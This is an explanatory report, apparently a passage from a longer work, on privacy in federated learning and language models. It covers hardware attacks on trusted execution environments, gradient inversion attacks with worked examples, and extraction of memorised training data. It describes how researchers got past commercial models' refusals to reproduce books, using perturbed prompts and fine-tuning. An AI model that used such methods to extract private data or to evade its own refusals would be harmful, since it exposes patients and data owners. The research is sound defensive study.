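So far Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, which are tiny next to large language models.

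### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two families of hardware that Google's system uses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device let them extract cryptographic keys from both AMD's and Intel's hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Someone with the keys that sign attestations could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one.

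AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack exposed encrypted data, but said it planned no countermeasures because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), as it had after two similar attacks on older memory.

An intruder would struggle to attach a device to a server in a guarded data centre, but some of the staff could do it. Trusted execution environments are supposed to protect data from the operator, yet the operator is best placed to carry out this attack. Users therefore still rely on the operator's locks and staff vetting to prevent physical tampering.

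Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates one that uses only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Google's own researchers found six kinds of indirect clue, such as the length of an encrypted message, that an insider could use to get around differential privacy in a closely related system. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) devised defences for two of them and had built one into their software. The other four remained open research problems.

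Google's new design reveals less than the old one when it works, but exposes more if the hardware's protections fail. An attacker who took over the old server but still followed the protocol would have seen sums of updates. For the Japanese keyboard, the new system collected encrypted training data from 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and an attacker who defeated the hardware's protections could read that data directly. The decryption keys expire, which limits how long the data are at risk, but Google enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

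### Five drug companies and one model

AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used federated learning to further train a public version of OpenFold3 on 20,167 private protein structures, because each company had structures that it wouldn't show the others. Their partnership was announced on 1 October 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

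Training on data from five companies raised the share of drug-like molecules that the model placed correctly from 28.9% to 46.8% on 1,056 structures held back for testing, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The model also beat every version trained on a single company's data. The test structures came from the same five companies, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of molecule.

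Apheris' stated guarantees for its *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* are weaker than Google's. Apheris promises that data never leave a company's own environment, that each company decides which computations may run on its data, and that attack tests confirm that the trained models don't leak. Such tests can show that known attacks fail, but they put no mathematical limit on what a new attack could reveal. Apheris gives no epsilon, and with only five companies taking part, adding enough noise to hide one company's entire contribution would probably have ruined the model.

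A single software fault could also have affected all five companies. They all installed Apheris' software, which runs on the open-source framework NVIDIA FLARE, and connected their data directly to the machines that did the training. During preparation, Apheris found a memory leak in a package the framework used, an ordinary bug that could have halted training at every company. A tampered package, like the LiteLLM versions that reached Mercor, might have been able to read all five companies' structures. The companies allowed only outgoing connections, which keeps outsiders from connecting in, but malicious code could have tried to hide stolen structures in the outgoing updates, which were large enough to hold many of them.

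Apheris describes its method of combining the updates as privacy-preserving but does not name it. If its server received the updates unmasked, an intruder on the server could have collected about 2 gigabytes from each company every few minutes. Whether the structures stayed secret would then have depended on how much of a molecule someone can reconstruct from an update.

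## Recovering training data from model updates

The five drug companies that trained OpenFold3 together kept their protein structures in-house and regularly sent out model updates of about 2 gigabytes each. Premise 4 requires that nobody can recover the training data from an update. This is false for the simplest models, where the data can be recovered with a division.

### One unit and one example

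Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its number of rooms and its floor:

price = w₁ × rooms + w₂ × floor + b

The constant b is the model's bias. A client trains the model on one flat with 3 rooms on the fifth floor, so the input is (3, 5). The prediction is too high by 0.2, so the error is 0.2.

To correct the model, the client calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how strongly that parameter affects the mistake. Raising b raises the prediction by the same amount, so the gradient for b is the error, 0.2. Raising w₁ has three times the effect, because the model multiplies w₁ by the number of rooms, 3, so its gradient is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The gradient for w₂ is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0.

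The server receives the weight gradients (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient 0.2. It divides the first by the second and gets (3, 5), the client's data. In general:

input = (error × input) / error = weight gradient / bias gradient

Clients often send the change in each parameter instead of the gradient. The same division still works, because the change is the gradient times a fixed step size, which cancels out. The server also has the model, so it can calculate the prediction for (3, 5), subtract the error of 0.2 and get the flat's price.

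A neural network's first layer may contain a thousand units like this one, each with its own weights and bias. Usually a unit passes on its result if the result is positive and otherwise outputs zero. An example that leaves a unit at zero adds nothing to that unit's gradients. The later layers affect the size of the error that reaches each unit, but the division cancels any nonzero error.

### Why batches mix examples

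Suppose the client also trains on a second flat at the same time. This flat has one room and is on the second floor, and the model's prediction for it is too low by 0.1. Its weight gradients are −0.1 × (1, 2) = (−0.1, −0.2), and its bias gradient is −0.1. The client sends only the totals for both flats, which are (0.5, 0.8) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (5, 8), a flat with five rooms on the eighth floor, which isn't in the client's data.

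When a batch contains hundreds of examples, the server receives one such mixture from each unit. Attackers have two main ways to recover the individual examples. They can search for a batch that would have produced the same update, or they can take control of the server and choose a model that keeps the examples from mixing.

### Searching for data that match the update

A search starts with random noise in place of the client's data. The attacker calculates the update that this noise would have produced, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the noise to make the two more alike. After thousands of adjustments, the noise may have turned into the client's photograph. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x′ that minimises

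‖gradient(x′) − observed gradient‖²

In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han recovered training examples from a model's gradient by searching for inputs and labels that would produce the same gradient. In 2020, other researchers showed how to read a single example's label, such as "cat", directly from the gradient of the last layer, so the search no longer had to guess it. The same year, Jonas Geiping and colleagues recovered much clearer images by comparing the direction of each candidate image's gradient with that of the real one and favouring smooth images, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

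The attacker in these experiments only had to observe an honest training process. But *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early searches worked only on batches of up to about 50 images, and that even then the results were noisy.

By 2022, researchers were also studying servers that alter the model to expose training data. Liam Fowl and colleagues changed the model's structure to separate the examples. Yuxin Wen and colleagues changed its parameters so that one chosen example dominated the update. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues set the first layer's weights so that many units would each respond to only one example, and recovered about half of a batch of 100.

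Geometry limits which examples can be isolated in this way. A unit responds to everything on one side of a straight boundary through the data, so it can single out an example only at the outer edge of the batch. Diana and colleagues proved that for several common kinds of random data, the share of examples at the edge shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. The limit is tightest for tables with few columns, which made tabular data look fairly safe.

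### Separating examples with parallel boundaries

The hyperplane attack, which Diana and colleagues published in May 2025, overcomes this limit by comparing units with each other. The server gives every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different bias.

Suppose both units add a flat's number of rooms to its floor number, which gives 8 for the first flat and 3 for the second. Unit A responds to totals above 5 and unit B to totals above 0. The server sets the later layers so that each flat's error is the same at both units.

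| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Division gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A (first flat only) | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.2 | (3, 5) |
| Unit B (both flats) | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.1 | (5, 8) |
| B minus A (second flat only) | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.1 | (1, 2) |

The server doesn't know in advance where to put the boundaries, so it spaces them evenly in the first round. In later rounds, it adds boundaries wherever two neighbouring units gave different results. This method requires the client to use the same data in every round.

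Diana and colleagues tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 units in its first layer. Their tabular data were readings from smartphones worn by 30 people, with 561 numbers per record. The attack recovered 99.98% of a batch of 4,096 records after 50 rounds, while Boenisch's method recovered 2.23%. The attack also recovered whole batches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, within 10 rounds.

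The attack had recovered 0.15% of the smartphone records after one round and 32% after five. A client that took part only once would therefore have exposed almost none of its records.

### Knowing which records are real

An attacker can usually tell when a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but a false row in a table can look as plausible as a true one. The hyperplane attack can produce false rows because it stops dividing the data when two boundaries are very close together. If two records lie between them, the attack returns a mixture of the two as if it were a real record.

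*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) added a test for whether the server has isolated a single record. The server alters the last layer between rounds, which changes each record's error. If only one record lies between two boundaries, its weight gradients change in size but keep their proportions. For example, the flat (3, 5) might give (0.6, 1.0) in one round and (0.3, 0.5) in the next. If two records lie there, the proportions change too, because the two errors change by different amounts. The server can therefore stop searching between two boundaries when the proportions stay the same.

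The target was a three-layer network training on 2,048 records from ACS Income, a dataset based on an American census survey. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and had confirmed them all by round 12, with no false records. The 2025 attack took 20 rounds, even with the best setting for when to stop, which a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, the 2025 attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones.

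The new attack requires only the range of values each column can take, not a sample of similar data. It also recovers the number the model is learning to predict, which for these records is a person's income. If a hospital or bank trained such a model in this way, an intruder who controlled the server for twelve rounds could obtain much the same records as one who had copied the database.

### Photographs and text

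To recover a photograph, these two attacks need the network's first layer to be fully connected. Image networks usually start with convolutional layers, which scan the picture for small patterns, and the fully connected layers come later. Dividing the gradients of a later layer returns only the output of the layers before it.

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the image from that output. Many images could usually have produced the same output, so the method picks the one that can be described with the fewest wave patterns. Image compression also relies on photographs needing few such patterns. The server sets the model's parameters to make reconstruction easier but doesn't change the model's structure, and it needs only one round.

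The researchers tested ARES on four-layer networks with batches of 32 to 256 images. They measured the quality of the recovered images on a logarithmic scale, where a 10-point increase means one-tenth the squared error. For ImageNet batches of 256, ARES scored 41.6, which means the error is hard to see, while the best older attack scored 14.9. The researchers calculated that two fully connected layers of 1,024 units each should allow the attack to recover over 80% of a batch of 384. Across their tests, measured recovery rates differed from the calculated ones by 3.5% on average.

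There is less evidence on text. Gong and colleagues tested their attack on passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles widely used to train language models. Its accuracy was 5.76% higher than an older attack's for batches of 32 and 15.71% higher for batches of 64, but these gains don't show how much of the text either attack recovered. They also attacked a plain four-layer network rather than a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Fowl and colleagues showed in 2023 that a server could recover text from a transformer by tampering with its parameters.

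### When adding up updates doesn't help

For the hyperplane attack, ten clients with 400 records each under secure aggregation are equivalent to one client with a batch of 4,000. Diana and colleagues expect that, given enough rounds, the attack could still recover all the records, though not necessarily which client each came from. This may do little to protect patients, because the details in a medical record can identify the patient.

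Summing updates also doesn't hide a value that only one client contributes. Suppose a simple text model has one parameter for each word, and only one of 1,000 clients has typed "chemotherapy". The other 999 updates are zero for that word's parameter, so the sum equals the one client's value. A dishonest server can cause this deliberately. Gong and colleagues gave each of ten clients a model with different parts switched off, so that their updates hardly overlapped. They recovered images from the sum with a quality score above 50, even with 640 images in the round.

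Sultan and colleagues' check that every client received the same model would catch this. But the check fails if the server sends everyone the same tampered model, as Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*. Some systems also send clients different models for legitimate reasons, such as personalisation. Clients could demand a cryptographic proof that the server calculated the model correctly from their last updates, but this would require a lot of computation.

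Suimon and colleagues change what the server can unmask. Their protocol reveals the sum at a position only if at least a minimum number of clients, *t*, have a value there that isn't zero:

1. Each client adds an extra mask to its update, but only at positions where its value isn't zero. It shares these masks with a small group of helpers chosen from the other users.
2. The server tells the helpers which clients have a value at each position.
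3. The helpers release the masks only for positions with at least *t* clients.

A server gains nothing by sending false information in the second step. If it reports that a client has a value where the client has none, the helpers release a mask that the client never added, and subtracting that mask produces a meaningless number.

When *t* is 3, the lone "chemotherapy" value stays hidden. But the server and the helpers still learn which positions each client filled in, and therefore which words the client typed. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk. They also suggest protecting only certain layers to save computation.

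The minimum doesn't stop an attacker from comparing two sums. Suppose records from clients A, B and C activate one unit, and the same records plus one from client D activate the next. Both sums involve at least three clients, so the protocol reveals both, and the difference between them is D's record. The hospital committees' two average ages revealed a patient's age in the same way.

### What noise costs

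Diana and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only robust defence they knew of was for clients to add noise to their own updates. In the first example, noise might turn the gradients (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2 into (0.64, 0.94) and 0.25. The division then gives about (2.6, 3.8) instead of (3, 5). If the error had been 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same noise would have been larger than the gradients themselves.

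The noise also makes the model less accurate. Ren and Zhang measured this in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They scored the similarity between the original images and those recovered by CI-Net, the strongest of the five attacks they tried, with 1 meaning identical.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Similarity of recovered images |
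|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Weaker noise | 87.1% | 0.94 |
| Stronger noise | 85.1% | 0.29 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| NODE, stronger setting | 90.2% | 0.08 |

The weaker noise cost four percentage points of accuracy and gave almost no protection against this attack.

NODE, Ren and Zhang's own defence, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), noise in the direction (−4, 3) is allowed, because a small step in that direction barely changes how well the model fits the data. NODE can therefore add much more noise, nearly five times the length of the gradient in the milder setting. On chest X-rays, this setting reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 89.8%, while the stronger ordinary noise reduced it to 85.0%.

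The attackers in these tests observed only the gradients. A dishonest server could send the same model to the same client 100 times and average the gradients it got back, which would shrink the noise to about half the length of the gradient. Ren and Zhang also prove that NODE matches the privacy of ordinary noise, but they assume that no example's gradient exceeds a fixed multiple of the average. Patients with very unusual scans, who are among those who most need protection, could break that assumption.

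A formal privacy guarantee reduces accuracy much more. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Standard federated averaging reached 70.0% accuracy. Adding enough noise for an epsilon of 4 lowered that to 29.1%, while random guessing would give about 10%. Two more refined methods reached 51% and 52% with the same epsilon. Ren and Zhang, by contrast, judged their noise only by whether five known attacks failed.

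Guo and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off. In their system, HyperFL++, clients share only the parameters of a helper network, which generates part of each client's model from a private list of numbers. That list and the model's final layer never leave the client. They report higher accuracy than federated averaging in most tests, although some of the gain may come from letting each client keep a final layer suited to its own data. They tested privacy with a search attack from 2020, run on one image at a time. The attack failed, but this is weak evidence that the system would protect data from a dishonest server in 2026.

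### How realistic the attacks are

Many of these demonstrations made things easy for the attacker, as some defenders admit. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, tested their defence on batches of a single image, with one pass through the data, and acknowledged that some of their settings might be unrealistic. Such settings are a reasonable way to test a defence under pressure, but recovering a photograph under them doesn't show that a real system would leak it.

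Sceptics object to four assumptions behind attacks that recover training data from model updates: small batches, little local training, labels that the attacker already knows, and a server that breaks the protocol in ways clients could notice.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes an attack that recovers training examples from a model update. The attack starts with any example that is the only one to activate some unit, and recovers it by division. It then tries each possible label until one reproduces the observed error, and this match also confirms that the example is real. Because the attacker knows the model, they can calculate what this example contributed to every other unit and subtract it. That leaves further units with only one unknown example, and the process repeats. Engineers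 use the same method to restore lost pieces of a digital message.

This attack works even if the server is completely honest. An attacker who only observed a single round recovered 94% to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images, and a complete batch of 64 tabular records. The best earlier attack of this kind recovered about 65 images on a network of the same width. The attack recovers unusual examples first because they are the most likely to be the only example that activates a given unit.

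| | Hyperplane attack (2025) | ARES (2026) | Verifiable attack (2026) | Peeling attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch in the main tests | 4,096 | 256 | 2,048 | 128 with an honest server |
| Needs a dishonest server | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs to know labels beforehand | No | No | No | No |
| Rounds needed | 10 to 50 | 1 | 11 or 12 | 1 |
| Works after several local passes | Untested | Yes, on batches of 8 | Main tests use one step | Untested |

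Batch size and known labels are therefore no longer good reasons for confidence, at least for simple networks. However, the peeling attack needs a fully connected first layer, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested their honest server only on a model with random starting weights. That matches the first round of training, but a partly trained model may respond differently.

The objection about cheating holds only in part. The attacks from 2025 and 2026 don't alter the model's structure, but the hyperplane and verifiable attacks give every unit in the first layer identical weights. A simple program could detect this if someone wrote it and ran it on the clients' side. Hospitals could insist on such a check, but a phone's owner usually runs whatever software the company supplies. Even if the company is honest, an intruder on its server could cheat in the same way.

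Local training is the sceptics' strongest remaining argument. In federated averaging, a client's model changes after each local step, so the update combines gradients from a series of models that the server never sees. Gong and colleagues estimated those models by assuming that the client's model moved in equal steps. This worked better than an older attack, but only on batches of eight skin images. Diana and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a dishonest server could set a tiny step size so that the model hardly changed, but they hadn't tried it. They left clients that train on several small batches in turn as an open problem.

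The OpenFold3 project had some of this protection. Its companies trained for ten steps between updates, on a far more complicated model than any in these experiments, and none of the attacks described here has recovered a protein structure from such an update. But anyone who copied the updates could keep them and try new attacks on them as they appear, which is another reason to delete them promptly.

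## Training data that can be recovered from the finished model

A developer can delete model updates after applying them, but it builds the finished model for people to use. Suppose the developer with ten compartments trains one language model on all of them. An attacker who takes over the speech engineer's account can open one compartment, but any customer can query the model trained on all ten. Whether premise 4 holds (that what leaves a compartment does not reveal its contents) then depends on how much of its training data the model can reproduce.

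### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its clinical notes, and one note reads "Maria Lenz came in on 3 May with a perforated ulcer."

A model has memorised a note in its training data if its parameters store information about that note. It then gives the note's wording an unusually high probability. For example, after the words "Maria Lenz came in on 3 May with a", the model might give "perforated ulcer" a probability of 20%, compared with 0.01% if it had been trained without the note.

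Extraction means getting the model to output text it memorised from its training data. If the model has a 20% chance of completing a memorised note each time an attacker types the first half, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing the second half at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. An insurer who has heard a rumour about Lenz's ulcer can compare the probability the model gives to a sentence about the ulcer with the probabilities it gives to invented ones, such as Lenz coming in with a broken wrist. If the ulcer sentence is far more probable, the hospital probably trained the model on a note about it, which would confirm the rumour even though the model never printed the note.

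People can extract training text from a model only if the model has memorised it, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that a failed extraction doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the text. The paper cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, and notes that a model is more likely to memorise text that appears there many times.

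### Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model can also reproduce a training sentence simply because the sentence is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from those data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens are about 37 words.)

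The model got the next ten tokens right for 7.5% of the passages. It also got them right for about 1.8% of passages from Wikipedia entries dated after its training data ended, which it can't have memorised. Chance could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. When the researchers required the next 50 tokens to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

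This comparison also works as membership inference, which tests whether a passage was in the training data, because a model can only memorise text it was trained on. The researchers calculated the exact probability of each 50-token continuation and set a cut-off that would wrongly flag about 0.1% of new passages. Only about 2.7% of the training passages scored above it, so an attacker with one short passage would usually fail to find out whether this model had trained on it.

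Tests on whole books gave stronger results. Cooper and colleagues scored overlapping 50-token passages from four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. For each book, they also took a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training data ended, and removed quotations from older works that the model could have memorised. They used the highest passage score from the newer book as the cut-off. Passages that scored above it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

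Most of this text would never appear in an answer. The cut-offs were probabilities of at most one in 10²¹. At a thousand tries a second, a passage with that probability would take about seven times the age of the universe to be almost certain to appear. Cooper and colleagues therefore count text as extractable only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. At 100,000 tries per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

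The other 56% isn't necessarily safe from someone who has the weights, because that person can test guesses by calculating the probability the model assigns to any text. If a model had memorised Lenz's note too weakly to print it, a thief could still score a list of 1,000 diagnoses and see whether one was unusually probable.

### Books from four commercial models

Companies train their commercial models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested these safeguards in August and September 2025.

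They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers kept resending the instruction with random misspellings, shuffled words and changes of case until one version worked. They then repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any further text from the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

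| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words, so the matches are very unlikely to be coincidental. As a check, they tried the attack on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data cutoff of all four models, and it failed at the first step on every model. They used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking of the companies' safeguards.

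GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. The researchers noticed that it sometimes refused a request and then complied with the same request later.

Harry Potter is close to a worst case. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama had memorised heavily, and in most of their experiments they still recovered 10% or less. A famous novel may appear in the training data many times, as whole copies and as quotations, while a clinical note may appear once. But private data contain repetition too. An email thread might hold 30 copies of its first message because every reply quotes it, and a company's code might contain the same password in dozens of files.

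### What fine-tuning brings back

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their own. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to get around the refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami to turn plot summaries into full passages. Then they gave the models summaries of books by other authors.

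Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models produced exact passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real novels restores access to text that the models had memorised earlier.

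Liu and colleagues' best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) points out that the figure counts any match of five or more words, such as "at the end of the", while researchers normally require about 37. Liu and colleagues also generated 100 versions of every passage, which gave such phrases many chances to appear. The summaries were half as long as the original passages and kept the same order of events, so they may have revealed some of the wording. Cooper also objected that Liu and colleagues' paper had no control experiments. That paper now reports two, which put the level expected from chance well below the results.

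Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports Cooper's main objection. In the experiments across authors, average coverage was 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book, were in matches of more than 50 words. There were striking exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where these long matches covered 68.9% of the book. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal much more memorised text.

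In a test of Llama 3.1 405B, the version Meta published before training it to follow instructions readily reproduced books, while the version published after that training hardly did. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami's writing restored most of this ability. The text had been in the parameters throughout. A developer who trains a model not to disclose a compartment's contents may therefore be relying on a safeguard that a customer can remove by fine-tuning.

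### FlexOlmo: a separate module for each data owner

If all the data shape the same parameters, a developer can't cleanly remove one compartment's influence without retraining the model. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in July 2025, avoids this problem by giving each data owner its own part of the model. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router chooses which of several modules, called experts, process each token (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FLEXOLMO*).

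1. The organiser trains a model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's expert modules. It freezes the original modules and the rest of the model, so that they can't change, and trains only the duplicates on its private data. Because the frozen public modules take part in every calculation, the new ones learn to work alongside them.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that represents its subject matter. This list starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
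4. The owners send their modules and lists to the organiser, who joins them into one model. No owner ever shows its data to anyone else.
5. If an owner withdraws, the organiser removes that owner's modules and list. The rest of the model works without further training.

The router compares each token with every owner's list and gives each expert a score. Suppose a token in an equation scores 3 for the maths expert, 1 for the public expert and 0 for the code expert, and the model uses the two highest-scoring experts. The maths expert gets a weight of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%, and the public expert gets 12%. If they output 10 and 5, the combined output is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 5 = 9.4.

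Experts from different owners can be combined because each was trained to work with the same public expert. When the researchers skipped this step and let each owner train freely, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

An owner sends its module only once, so the organiser doesn't get the repeated updates that many gradient inversion attacks need. But the module has been trained at length on private data. The list of numbers also reveals something about the owner's documents, because it starts as their average.

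### What FlexOlmo costs and what it leaks

The researchers tested a version with four datasets (public web text, maths, educational text and code) on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| All data pooled, same computing power | 46.3 |
| All data pooled, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

The pooled model trained with the same amount of computation saw only half as much data, because training all the experts together takes about twice as much computation. Keeping the data apart therefore didn't lower the score when computation was fixed, but the score was 3.7 points below that of a pooled model trained on all the data. The score of 47.8 also includes an optional step in which each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the organiser uses them to adjust the router. The choice of documents is another clue to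 what the owner holds. Without this step, FlexOlmo scored 46.7.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the private data could leak by giving the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset. They generated ten 256-token continuations per document and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

- The public model, which had no maths dataset in its training, produced 0.1% of the documents.
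- An ordinary model that continued training on the maths dataset, with no separate modules, produced 1.6%.
- FlexOlmo with the maths expert produced 0.7%.

Subtracting the 0.1% that the public model could also reproduce leaves about 60 documents that FlexOlmo probably reproduced because of the maths data. Shi and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for their datasets, because the maths dataset was the smallest and the expert was trained on it three times. To check that their attack worked, they ran it on a model trained 100 times on a small dataset, and the extraction rate was 60%.

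A determined attacker might recover more than 0.7% of the documents. Ten tries per document is far fewer than the 100,000 that Cooper and colleagues consider realistic, and someone with the combined model's weights could also make the router always choose the maths expert. Losing 60 documents in 10,000 might be tolerable for a publisher, but if the owner is a hospital, each one could be a patient's file. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

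FlexOlmo's greatest advantage is that its experts can be removed. Taking out the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. No other expert trained on the news dataset, so the remaining experts cannot reproduce an article that appeared only there. But the organiser can remove an expert only from the copies it controls. Anyone who downloaded the model earlier still has the news expert, just as some institutions still have their copies of UK Biobank's data.

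### Permissions inside a model

An organiser could also leave out an expert for some users, so that only the finance department's questions reach the finance expert. Several other methods try to make one model respect different users' permissions. The important difference between them is whether the forbidden data are absent from the parameters that produce the answer or present but suppressed.

Some methods use adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights. A common kind of adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables of numbers, which might have only 65,536 entries in total. An organisation can therefore keep many adapters for one model.

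Permissioned LLMs, a 2025 design by Bargav Jayaraman and colleagues, uses a separate adapter for each set of records that requires the same permission. When a user without access to the finance records asks a question, the system switches off the finance adapter, so the model can't use that adapter's data. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with its own and found that users without permission still got many correct answers. Those users were querying the original model or an adapter for another subject, so their answers can't have come from the forbidden adapter. Withholding an adapter can't hide facts that the original model already contains.

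LOCKET, which Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) describe in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, divides its adapters by what a user may see rather than by subject. A secret token at the start of the prompt selects an adapter that reveals personal details. Without the token, the user gets an adapter that masks them, and the details are absent except for any that the masking software missed. A stolen token works until the organisation cancels it. LOCKET is designed to stop attackers who can only send questions, since a thief with the adapter files could switch on the revealing adapter without a token.

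Other methods change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, AAAC, which averages the activations for sample questions from each department and uses each average as an anchor. If a new question's activations are close to the anchor for the user's department, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. If they are in between, AAAC moves them towards the permitted anchor and away from the forbidden ones.

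Suppose the permitted anchor is (1, 0), the only forbidden anchor is (0, 1), and the question's activations are (0.4, 0.6). Moving halfway to the permitted anchor adds (0.3, −0.3). Moving away from the forbidden anchor by a quarter of the original distance adds (0.1, −0.1). The result is (0.8, 0.2), which is much closer to the permitted anchor.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar intervention that changes only a few directions in the activations. In its tests, the sensitive medical records were in the prompt, so the results show how well PERMIT controls the use of a document, not whether it can hide memorised training data. The tests of AAAC also used ready-made models that had not been trained on any company's private records. Both methods suppress the forbidden data without removing them, and someone who copies the model can run it without the intervention.

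Li and colleagues instead fine-tune the model to check authorisation, which again only suppresses the data. Before answering, their model writes out which permission the question requires, which permissions the user has, and whether they match. Forcing a false "mismatch" into this text made the model refuse questions it should have answered. An attacker who controlled the text might be able to force a false "match" in the same way.

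Training a model to respect permissions doesn't always work well. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues fine-tuned six models to answer or refuse depending on the user's position in a company (*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, 2025). On one dataset, the models answered between 24% and 34% of unauthorised requests. The dataset was hard because requests for different roles were often about similar topics, as they might be in a real company.

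*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for models that anyone can download. A secret key specifies how to swap the positions of about 5% of the parameters. The parameters form a public model in their normal order, and a model that can also recall private facts in the secret order. Every copy therefore contains the private facts, but the public model doesn't produce them. El Feghali and colleagues prefer this to a password in the prompt because earlier research showed that fine-tuning on a few examples could unlock password-protected models.

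| Method | Forbidden data for a user without permission | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissioned LLMs | Absent from the active adapter | Authorised users got 65.2% of questions about dangerous subjects right, against 68.2% with ordinary fine-tuning (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| LOCKET | Absent, apart from details that masking missed | The system chose the correct adapter in 100% of tests |
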